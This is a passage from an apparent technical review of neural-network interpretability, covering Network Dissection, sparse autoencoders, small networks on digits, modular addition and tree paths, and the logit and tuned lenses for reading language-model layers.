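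The training task also affects which concepts appear. Networks trained on scenes contained more object units than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene consists of many objects. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour units, presumably because its input never contained colour.

### Deeper networks and rotated units

Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of five networks and concluded that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. ResNet-152 matched the most concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But the order doesn't follow depth exactly. DenseNet-161 is deeper than ResNet-152, and GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, is deeper than VGG-16.

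Width could also explain the ranking, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256. VGG-16 matched the most concepts relative to its number of units. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts appeared, although accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that depth itself produces units people can name.

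A unit could match a concept only because almost any direction in the activation space would. "Network Dissection" tested this by randomly rotating the 256-dimensional space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the original ones. The number of matched concepts fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers and got 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9 per cent with the original ones. So the task does not require single units to match concepts as well as they do in this network. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts while leaving accuracy about the same. Details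 of design and training can therefore determine whether single units are readable, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky also found when they changed the non-linear function.

Readable units can also affect the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all others, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5. Keeping only those 20 of the layer's 512 units gave an accuracy of 77.7 per cent. The network therefore builds its scene labels largely from a few units that respond to relevant objects, which fits compositional assembly. The experiment tested only this last step, so it doesn't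 show that earlier layers also build the objects from parts.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

A unit's label can be roughly right without letting people predict when the unit will respond. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could make such predictions. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that barely excited it, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. The example images were either photographs or feature visualisations. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

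The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and these had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Feature visualisations helped people less than photographs did for all nine networks.

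In most of the networks, a layer's relative depth did not predict how well people could interpret its units. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, where units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much smaller correlations between depth and interpretability, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

The human experiment and Network Dissection measure different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the rise that Network Dissection finds. A person can recognise a pattern of fine diagonal stripes in a new photograph without having a word for it, whereas Network Dissection needs a matching word in its list. The human experiment also left out the earliest convolutional layers.

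The 80 per cent figure applies only to images that excite a unit extremely strongly or weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two networks with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and kept the examples the same. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and was close to chance there when the examples were feature visualisations. Some units that had been easy to predict in the original test were no longer easy. People had learned what excites a unit most, which did not reliably predict its response to less extreme images. The same limit applies to Network Dissection, which uses only the strongest half per cent of activations.

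Even the original scores overstated how much people learned from the strongly exciting examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced those examples with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer. They could often rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the examples that hardly excited the unit. In the original experiment, people had scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the gain is larger for ViT-B/32, at about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

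Zimmermann and others later replaced the human judges with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that its scores agree with people's, and that the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. The suspected cause is that one unit often has to serve several unrelated purposes.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

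A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are units, which makes single units respond to unrelated things. For example, a layer with two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the feature's direction. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. When A and B are both present, their readings fall to 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well if features rarely occur together. But the first unit alone is hard to interpret, because its activation changes with all three features.

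A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such features. It is a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With h for the activations,

a = relu(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, meaning one direction, and the matching number in a says how strongly it is present. The dictionary has many more entries than h has dimensions, often ten times as many or more. In the standard version, training minimises

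loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing h, and the second penalises using entries. Suppose using an entry with a strength of 2 lowers the squared error by 1. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, so the entry is worth using, but with λ = 1 the penalty is 2, so the entry's strength stays at zero. Researchers usually fix the length of the entries, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking a and lengthening the entries to match. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

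The loss used to train SAEs does not measure whether people can understand the resulting features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the usual quality measures predict this for SAEs trained on image networks. A language model described each feature from captions of the image patches that activated it, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other patches. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and true activations. Measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity did not correlate with this score or with one another.

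A description based on the images that activate a feature most strongly can also include things that merely tend to appear alongside the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids this by giving a vision network a blank white image, activating the feature artificially, and having a connected language model describe what the image appears to contain.

Colin and colleagues tested how well people could interpret SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw what excited a feature and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image, so they couldn't succeed by ruling out a wrong photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, a ViT-B trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of about the same size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to score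 higher. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that progress in vision models has not made them easier to interpret. Because this test used SAE features, superposition in single units can't be the whole reason. However, the comparison covers only the last layer of each model's image network, so it can't show how interpretability changes with depth.

### Features by depth in language models

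*Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early account of how SAE features differ by layer. Researchers trained SAEs on the MLP activations of an eight-layer transformer (layers 0 to 7). Features in layers 2 and 3 often responded to one particular token in a particular context, such as a colon in a news heading. The most abstract features seemed to be in layers 4 to 6, and included ones for causes of death, body language and conflicts between people. Features in the last layer were simpler, often responding to single tokens and predicting plausible next ones, as features in a one-layer model do.

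These observations are tentative. The researchers had not counted features systematically, and they were looking mainly for ones that might matter for safety, so emotional and violent themes are probably over-represented. They asked readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting. (In small networks trained on MNIST, the features they found mostly matched whole digits drawn in a certain way.)

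Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured two more specific properties in random samples of 100 features per layer, from Gemma-2 models with 26 and 42 layers. They first applied the model's output step to each feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens it most favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that most excite the feature which also appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral text "In my experience," and strengthened the feature greatly. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, and calculated

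(1 − r/V) · p

The output score is the increase in this value over the unaltered model.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. For example, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but strengthening it either had no clear effect or made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write fluent sentences about hair.

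Both scores were low for features in the middle layers, but these features may still be meaningful, because the scores can miss the abstract features that Anthropic described. For example, a feature for conflicts between people would respond to many different words, few of which would be among its 20 favoured tokens, so its input score would be low even if its meaning was clear.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language model describe both what activates a feature and which tokens become more likely when the feature is strengthened. They tested 50 features from each of five layers of the 26-layer Gemma-2 model. To score an input description, they had a language model write texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, then combined the success rates on both. The score for an output description is the share of the total increase in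 token scores that the description covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppresses. The model that wrote the descriptions could then revise them for up to ten rounds.

| Layer | Input description, first attempt | Input description, revised | Output description, first attempt | Output description, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
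| 12 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On the first attempt, input descriptions were best at layer 0 and output descriptions were best at layer 24, in line with the scores of Arad and colleagues. After revision, the differences were small and the output descriptions showed no trend with depth. Much of the initial difference therefore reflects how hard it was to find a good description. An explainer that stops early could make some layers look less meaningful than they are.

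The revised output descriptions at layer 0 are compatible with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers. Arad and colleagues' score depends on how much a feature raises the probability of its own tokens. Liu and colleagues divide by the total increase, which removes the size of the effect, so even a weak effect can be described accurately.

### Why the two peaks differ

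Few operations separate a feature in an early layer from the text, so a word or a spelling is often enough to describe what activates it. But many later layers can transform or cancel its effect before it reaches the output. Few layers remain after a feature close to the output, so its effect on the next token is direct, but what activates it may depend on everything the earlier layers have computed from the context. A feature in the middle layers can summarise a whole passage and influence the output only through other features. This would explain why abstract features are most common in the middle layers, and why they do badly on simple tests of their relation to the input or the output.

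The words a feature promotes can also differ in meaning from the texts that activate it. Liu and colleagues found 215 features with good descriptions of both, and in 71 per cent of them the two descriptions did not express the same concept. One feature in layer 12 responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature would leave out what it promotes.

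In image classifiers, units match more named objects towards the end of the network, whereas in language models the early features are easy to name. This is probably because a language model's input already consists of words, while a classifier receives pixels and has to produce the name of a class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues also dissected a network that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens, where neither the input nor the output consists of names. The units that matched the most objects and parts were in layer 5 of 15.

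## Small networks taken apart on simple and multi-step tasks

People can name only some of the units in networks with millions of weights, so researchers have also studied small networks built for handwritten digits, arithmetic and paths through trees. A person could check every weight in a network with a few dozen hidden units trained on an easy task, but the smallest networks were not the ones researchers understood best.

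### One hidden layer on MNIST

A digit classifier without a hidden layer is easy to interpret. It has one weight per pixel for each digit, so each digit's weights form an image showing which pixels count for or against it. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that with even a single hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable to them, and that they knew of no explanation of how such simple networks classify digits.

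The researchers suspected superposition and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ReLU networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the resulting features each matched one way of drawing a particular digit and raised that digit's output score. The researchers saw only templates of whole digits, although they had thought they might find strokes, loops or edges that different digits could share. This makes some sense, because a network without a hidden layer has one template per digit, and having several is an obvious improvement. Superposition also works well when features rarely interfere with each other, and these templates rarely do because each image shows only one digit.

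However, Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether these were the network's own features or just clusters of similar images. If a network had a definite number of features, the SAE's error might fall quickly until the dictionary reached that number and then level off. They found no such pattern. A low error required either about as many features as images in the dataset or many features active at once. They also considered that very small networks may be peculiar and have no clean abstractions to find.

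Two later methods start by recording which neurons are on or off. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) collect the on-off patterns that inputs from a class produce, then write equations that only those patterns satisfy. In their XOR network, one hidden neuron switches on when at least one input is 1, and the other only when both are. The equations for the answer 1 require the first neuron to be on, the second to be off, and exactly one input to be 1.

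The MNIST network studied by Yerrapati and colleagues has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, which allow 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) on-off patterns, so they use simpler summaries. For each neuron, they average the images that switch it on and subtract the average of those that don't, then examine its weights to the ten outputs. They found that every digit depends on several neurons, some counting for it and others against it, but they didn't alter any neurons to test these readings. On-off patterns also discard how strongly a neuron responds, so two images with the same pattern can in principle get different labels.

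Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, look for groups of neurons that matter jointly. They represent each neuron's state as +1 (on) or −1 (off) and write an output score as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of some neurons' states. A large coefficient for a pair means the combination matters, even if neither neuron is informative alone, as with the two inputs of XOR. When they trained an MNIST network with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the important groups became smaller and more neurons duplicated one another. The method gives sensible results when applied to the pixels, such as the bar in the middle that separates an 8 from a 0. It also finds groups in the hidden layer, but Reing and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of these groups is no longer intuitively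 clear.

### An easy and a hard pair of digits

Telling two digits apart is easier than telling ten apart, and some pairs are easier than others. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) used a standard measure of visual similarity to choose the easiest and hardest pairs of classes in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For MNIST, the easiest pair was 0 and 7, and the hardest was 7 and 9. For Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives classes 0 and 7 for both pairs, which must be a misprint.

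They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, 100 times per task, and then altered the weights without any retraining:

| Change to the weights | 0 and 7 | 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 98% correct | over 98% correct |
| Replace every weight by +1 or −1, keeping its sign | small loss | close to guessing (50%) |
| Remove the weakest weights first | accuracy holds up for longer | accuracy falls much sooner |
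| Add random noise to every weight | more robust | less robust |
| Shuffle the sizes of the weights, keeping each sign in place | small loss | large loss |

They also flipped the signs of the weakest weights. This improved the networks whose weights they had already reduced to +1 and −1, as did adding a moderate amount of noise. Removing weak weights had the most dramatic effect. The reduced network for 7 and 9 started near chance, then improved abruptly once enough weak weights were gone. At some points it outperformed the unreduced network with the same number of weights removed.

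A likely reason is that the reduction makes weak weights as influential as strong ones. Weights of 0.9, −0.8, 0.05 and 0.04 become 1, −1, 1 and 1, so two connections that hardly mattered now count as much as the other two. Removing the weak weights before the reduction avoids this. For 0 and 7, the remaining signal is apparently large enough to outweigh the disturbance.

Jankowski and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by how much accuracy a network loses when its weights are altered. Across all pairs of digits, the loss from reducing weights to their signs and the loss from shuffling their sizes had a rank correlation of 0.96. This shows that the two measures agree, but not that either one measures difficulty. The independent evidence for that is how visually similar the digits in the chosen pairs are. The networks classified even the hard pairs very accurately before the changes,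 so "hard" here means that the solution depends on finely adjusted weights.

The hidden layer therefore learns a cruder and more robust solution to the easier task. None of these tests shows what a unit responds to, so they don't make the layer interpretable. Because the networks have only one hidden layer, the tests also can't show whether a harder task would use more layers. In DistilBERT, a language model fine-tuned to find names in text, the same changes did more harm in early layers than in late ones. This result concerns layer position rather than task difficulty, because the task stayed the same and damage near the input passes through more layers.

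### Bilinear layers

ReLU is part of what makes hidden layers hard to read. Whether a neuron is on depends on all its inputs together, so one can't tell from the weights alone what a given pixel will do. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a type of layer that replaces ReLU with multiplication:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If wₐ and vₐ are row a of the two weight tables, entry a of the result is (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x). An output score, such as the score for the digit 5, adds up these entries with weights uₐ:

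score = Σ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ uₐwₐvₐᵀ

Q contains one number for every ordered pair of inputs. The order makes no difference to the product of two inputs, so one can replace the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) by their average without changing the score. Q is then symmetric, and any symmetric table of numbers can be broken down into perpendicular directions eᵢ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λᵢ, its eigenvalue:

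score = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Suppose the score is x₁x₂. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue ½ and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −½, which gives

score = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂

If the inputs are +1 or −1, this score is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so a single bilinear unit computes XOR. The decomposition is exact and doesn't require running any data through the network.

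In a digit classifier with one bilinear layer, each eigenvector can be displayed as an image. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

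These include the strokes that Anthropic's researchers had looked for without success. However, the two groups used different networks and methods, so it isn't clear that bilinear networks work with strokes and ReLU networks with templates. For example, eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another, a constraint that SAE features don't have. Pearce and colleagues also had to add noise to the training images to get clean images. Without it, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the border. The researchers used the eigenvectors to design faint patterns for those pixels, and the network misclassified test images when the patterns were added. When they retrained the network from other random starts, the strongest eigenvectors had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

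The method is harder to apply in deep networks because it needs an output direction with a known meaning. The last layer has one for each digit, but earlier layers don't, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs when they studied a six-layer language model. One of its features becomes active on a word like "not" when other features are making negative words such as "bad" more likely, and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely instead. An approximation using just two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with this feature's true activation, and 0.76 when the feature was active. They say they picked this example for its clarity. Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as standard ones in language models, but researchers have to choose them before training or convert the network afterwards with further training.

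### A simple rule for the same images

In 2023, Stephen Casper published a convolutional network trained to sort MNIST digits into two classes by a simple secret rule, and challenged contestants to find the rule. The network was meant to output "true" for images that resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, with light and dark reversed.

The solvers needed the images, a hint and several methods to succeed. Of the 200 neurons in one hidden layer, they found 48 that responded to the 1, 31 that responded to its negative, and 121 that did nothing. Suppressing either of the two responsive groups reduced the network to guessing on the images that group was supposed to detect, but hardly affected its performance on other images. This was an ordinary ReLU network, so a hidden layer trained on MNIST images can be interpretable.

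Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from its weights alone. One eigenvalue was large and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector, e, looked like the target picture. The formula squares the match between e and the input x, so (e·x)² is high when the input strongly resembles the picture or its negative. This is almost exactly the rule the task uses, which makes the task unusually well suited to a bilinear layer. The result therefore shows how clean the method can be when the task and the layer have the same form.

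### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, where numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

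The network adds by rotation, which is easiest to picture on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and the answer is 2. The network does the same with 113 positions and several speeds of rotation. For a speed k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three stages:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), its coordinates on a circle, and does the same for b.
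2. The attention and MLP parts combine these into the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output step gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This cosine is at its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

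The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The five frequencies explain 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same. Predictions got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and improved when they kept only those five.

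So most neurons in this network have an exact role that can be checked, but a person wouldn't recognise it from examples. A neuron with frequency 42 goes through a full cycle every 2.7 numbers, so a list of the sums that activate it most would look arbitrary to anyone who wasn't thinking of waves.

Accuracy alone was also misleading about when the network learned this method. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured the effect on the memorised sums. They found that the rotation method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy rose only when a penalty on large weights made the network lose its memorised answers.

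Other networks add differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock", found an alternative they called "pizza", and showed that one network can run several methods in parallel. Networks without attention can use methods that don't involve these trigonometric identities, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, while earlier work found that one-layer MLPs use all of them (56 for the modulus 113), and that training settings can change the method. So we can't tell what a hidden layer contains just from knowing the task and seeing perfect accuracy.

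### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

A one-layer transformer can learn addition modulo 113. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. They wanted to see how a network spreads steps that depend on one another over several layers. Each tree has 16 nodes, and every node branches into at most two others. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The model has to write out the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

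Searching from the root would mean choosing between branches. It is easier to start at the goal, because every node has only one parent. The model does this before it writes each node. In the first layer, attention copies each connection's parent to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the last position in the text. In each later layer, attention looks up the node found so far, reads off its parent and writes that to the last position. If the path is A → B → C → D → E → F and the model is at A, the climb goes as follows:

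| Layer | Node written to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | F, the goal |
| 2 | E |
| 3 | D |
| 4 | C |
| 5 | B, the correct next step |
| 6 | A, the current node |

With six layers, the model can climb at most five connections. When the goal is closer than that, the last attention layers stop climbing.

Linear probes supported the first stage. Before layer 1, a probe could hardly identify a connection from the activations at its child's position, but after layer 1 it did so perfectly. For the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter test. For example, if the attention in layer 4 writes the node three connections above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. They swapped these outputs layer by layer, and the model kept nearly 100 per cent of its performance for paths of up to five connections.

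For longer paths, the model uses spare positions in the text, such as commas, as working memory. At these positions, the first four layers climb the tree in the same way from other nodes while also climbing from the goal. If one position holds B → C → G, where G is the goal, and another holds A → E → B, the last layers can join them at B. To test this, the researchers replaced the contents of the spare positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four connections, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

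The model also has a shortcut for when the climb doesn't reach far enough. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since a node without children would be a dead end. It works particularly well on long paths, because a path that uses most of the 16 nodes leaves few for side branches.

This is the clearest example so far of compositional assembly in a trained network, since each step of the climb needs the result of the one before. Longer paths use more layers only up to five connections, after which the model relies on parallel work and guessing. It didn't learn anything as general as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths, which doubles the length of path it can find with every round.

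Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the connections from the bottom of the tree to the top, though they saw similar mechanisms with other orders. Unlike ordinary text, the input also used different symbols for the same node as a parent and as a child. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in one-layer transformers that write out intermediate steps. These models first write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, so they work through the steps in text instead of across layers.

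### Is it the size or the structure?

Small size doesn't explain which of these networks researchers managed to understand. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 64 neurons has about 51,000 weights. The addition network has over four times as many and the tree network has 1.2 million, yet researchers understand both much better. Nanda and colleagues also found broadly the same mechanism in deeper versions of the addition network, so the result didn't depend on having a single layer.

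The structure of the task fits the cases better. Addition and path finding have exact rules, so researchers could work out in advance what an intermediate result might look like. Causal scrubbing depends on this, because researchers have to know which inputs should be interchangeable. Nobody has a comparable rule for what makes an image a 5. Casper's challenge comes closest to a fair comparison, since it used the ordinary MNIST images and only the labels were simpler.

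But an exact rule helps researchers only if they analyze the network in terms that suit the operation. Multiplication modulo 113 has a rule as exact as addition's, and transformers learn it, yet their weights appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, and multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 = 5 modulo 7. When the waves are defined on these logarithms, the weights again use only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into clear groups. Similarly, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had to replace the waves with more general mathematical tools to explain networks trained on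 operations other than addition.

The multiplication network looked disordered until someone found the right description, so the MNIST digit classifiers may also have an order that nobody has found yet. The bilinear networks give some support to this, because they became partly readable without a known rule for digits. But there may be no short description to find, and recognising handwriting may require many overlapping templates.

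Knowing a task's structure can also lead researchers to overlook parts of how a network solves it. The rule for finding a path doesn't include a preference for nodes with children, and knowing the rule for addition doesn't reveal whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. If Brinkmann and colleagues had tested only short paths, the climb would have accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, and they could have missed both the spare positions and the shortcut.

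## Language models: what can be read from each layer

Researchers have not analyzed any large language model as thoroughly as the addition and tree networks. However, every layer of a language model adds to the same residual stream, so they can apply the output step after any layer to see which tokens already score highest. They can also train a separate probe for each layer, and they have used both methods to test whether easy predictions settle in earlier layers than hard ones.

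### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. With hₗ for the vector after layer l, Norm for the model's final normalisation and W_U for the weights of the output step,

LogitLens(hₗ) = W_U Norm(hₗ)

Applying the model's output step to a layer's hidden state gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. After the last layer, these scores are the model's output. After earlier layers, they are meaningful only if those layers store information in the directions that the output step uses.

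Suppose the vector has two activations, and the output step uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "the". If the final vector is (3, 1), the model predicts "Paris". An early layer might hold the same information in reverse order, as (1, 3), and a later layer might swap the numbers. The logit lens would then read "the" from the early layer, even though that layer already contains all the information needed to predict "Paris".

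The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by translating each layer's vector before it applies the output step:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

In the example, A would swap the two numbers back. Training finds a separate A and b for each layer and leaves the model unchanged. It minimises the average of

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability the model finally gives a token, q is the probability the lens gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A has almost 17 million weights per layer, so the tuned lens is a trained probe, while the logit lens has nothing to train.

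### Frequent words first

The two lenses give opposite results for the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and recorded the highest-ranked token after each layer. They grouped the tokens by how common they are, and the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text.

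At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens highest more than 75 per cent of the time, but these tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common ranked highest for about 10 per cent of passages in the early layers and about 40 per cent at the end. Almost 80 per cent of the layer-1 predictions from the top ten were later replaced, as were nearly all of those from outside the top 1,000. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine". In the early layers, little attention has been applied to bring in context, so the best available guess is a common word, which later layers replace with one that fits.

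When applied to early layers, the logit lens mostly produces tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues think the lens fails to decode these layers. Such tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary, so a garbled reading will usually produce one.

However, the pattern found with the tuned lens could come from the lens's training, even if the model guessed nothing. Suppose that 5 of 100 passages continue with "the" and each of the other 95 continues with a different word. If a layer's vectors contain no information about the next word, the best a lens can do is give "the" a probability of 5 per cent and each of the other words 1 per cent. It will then rank "the" highest for all 100 passages, and 95 of those readings will change at later layers.

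Gupta and colleagues considered this possibility and argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, since the lens is trained with the same objective at each one. But the lens in the example would fall back on "the" only where the vectors contain too little information, mainly in early layers. Their other test is more convincing. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B so that "the" counted a thousand times less in training, and it was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. The early vectors may therefore really favour "the", although the test covers only one word in one model. The results are stronger evidence that early layers rarely contain enough readable information to pick out the final token.

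### Which predictions settle early

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction highest. The table gives approximate averages for two 32-layer models. The facts come from questions the model answered correctly.

| Final prediction | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
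| Fact with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. But determiners such as "the" are among the most common tokens, so the lens often ranks them highest in early layers, when little information is available. If the final prediction is "the", the early reading counts as an early answer. If it is something else, the same reading counts as a guess that later layers replaced. The two cases look the same at layer 5, and an early reading can match the final prediction by chance.

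They repeated the measurement using the layer from which the final prediction stays ranked first, and found the same order. This rules out words that rank first only briefly, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a default guess that happens to be right may never lose first place.

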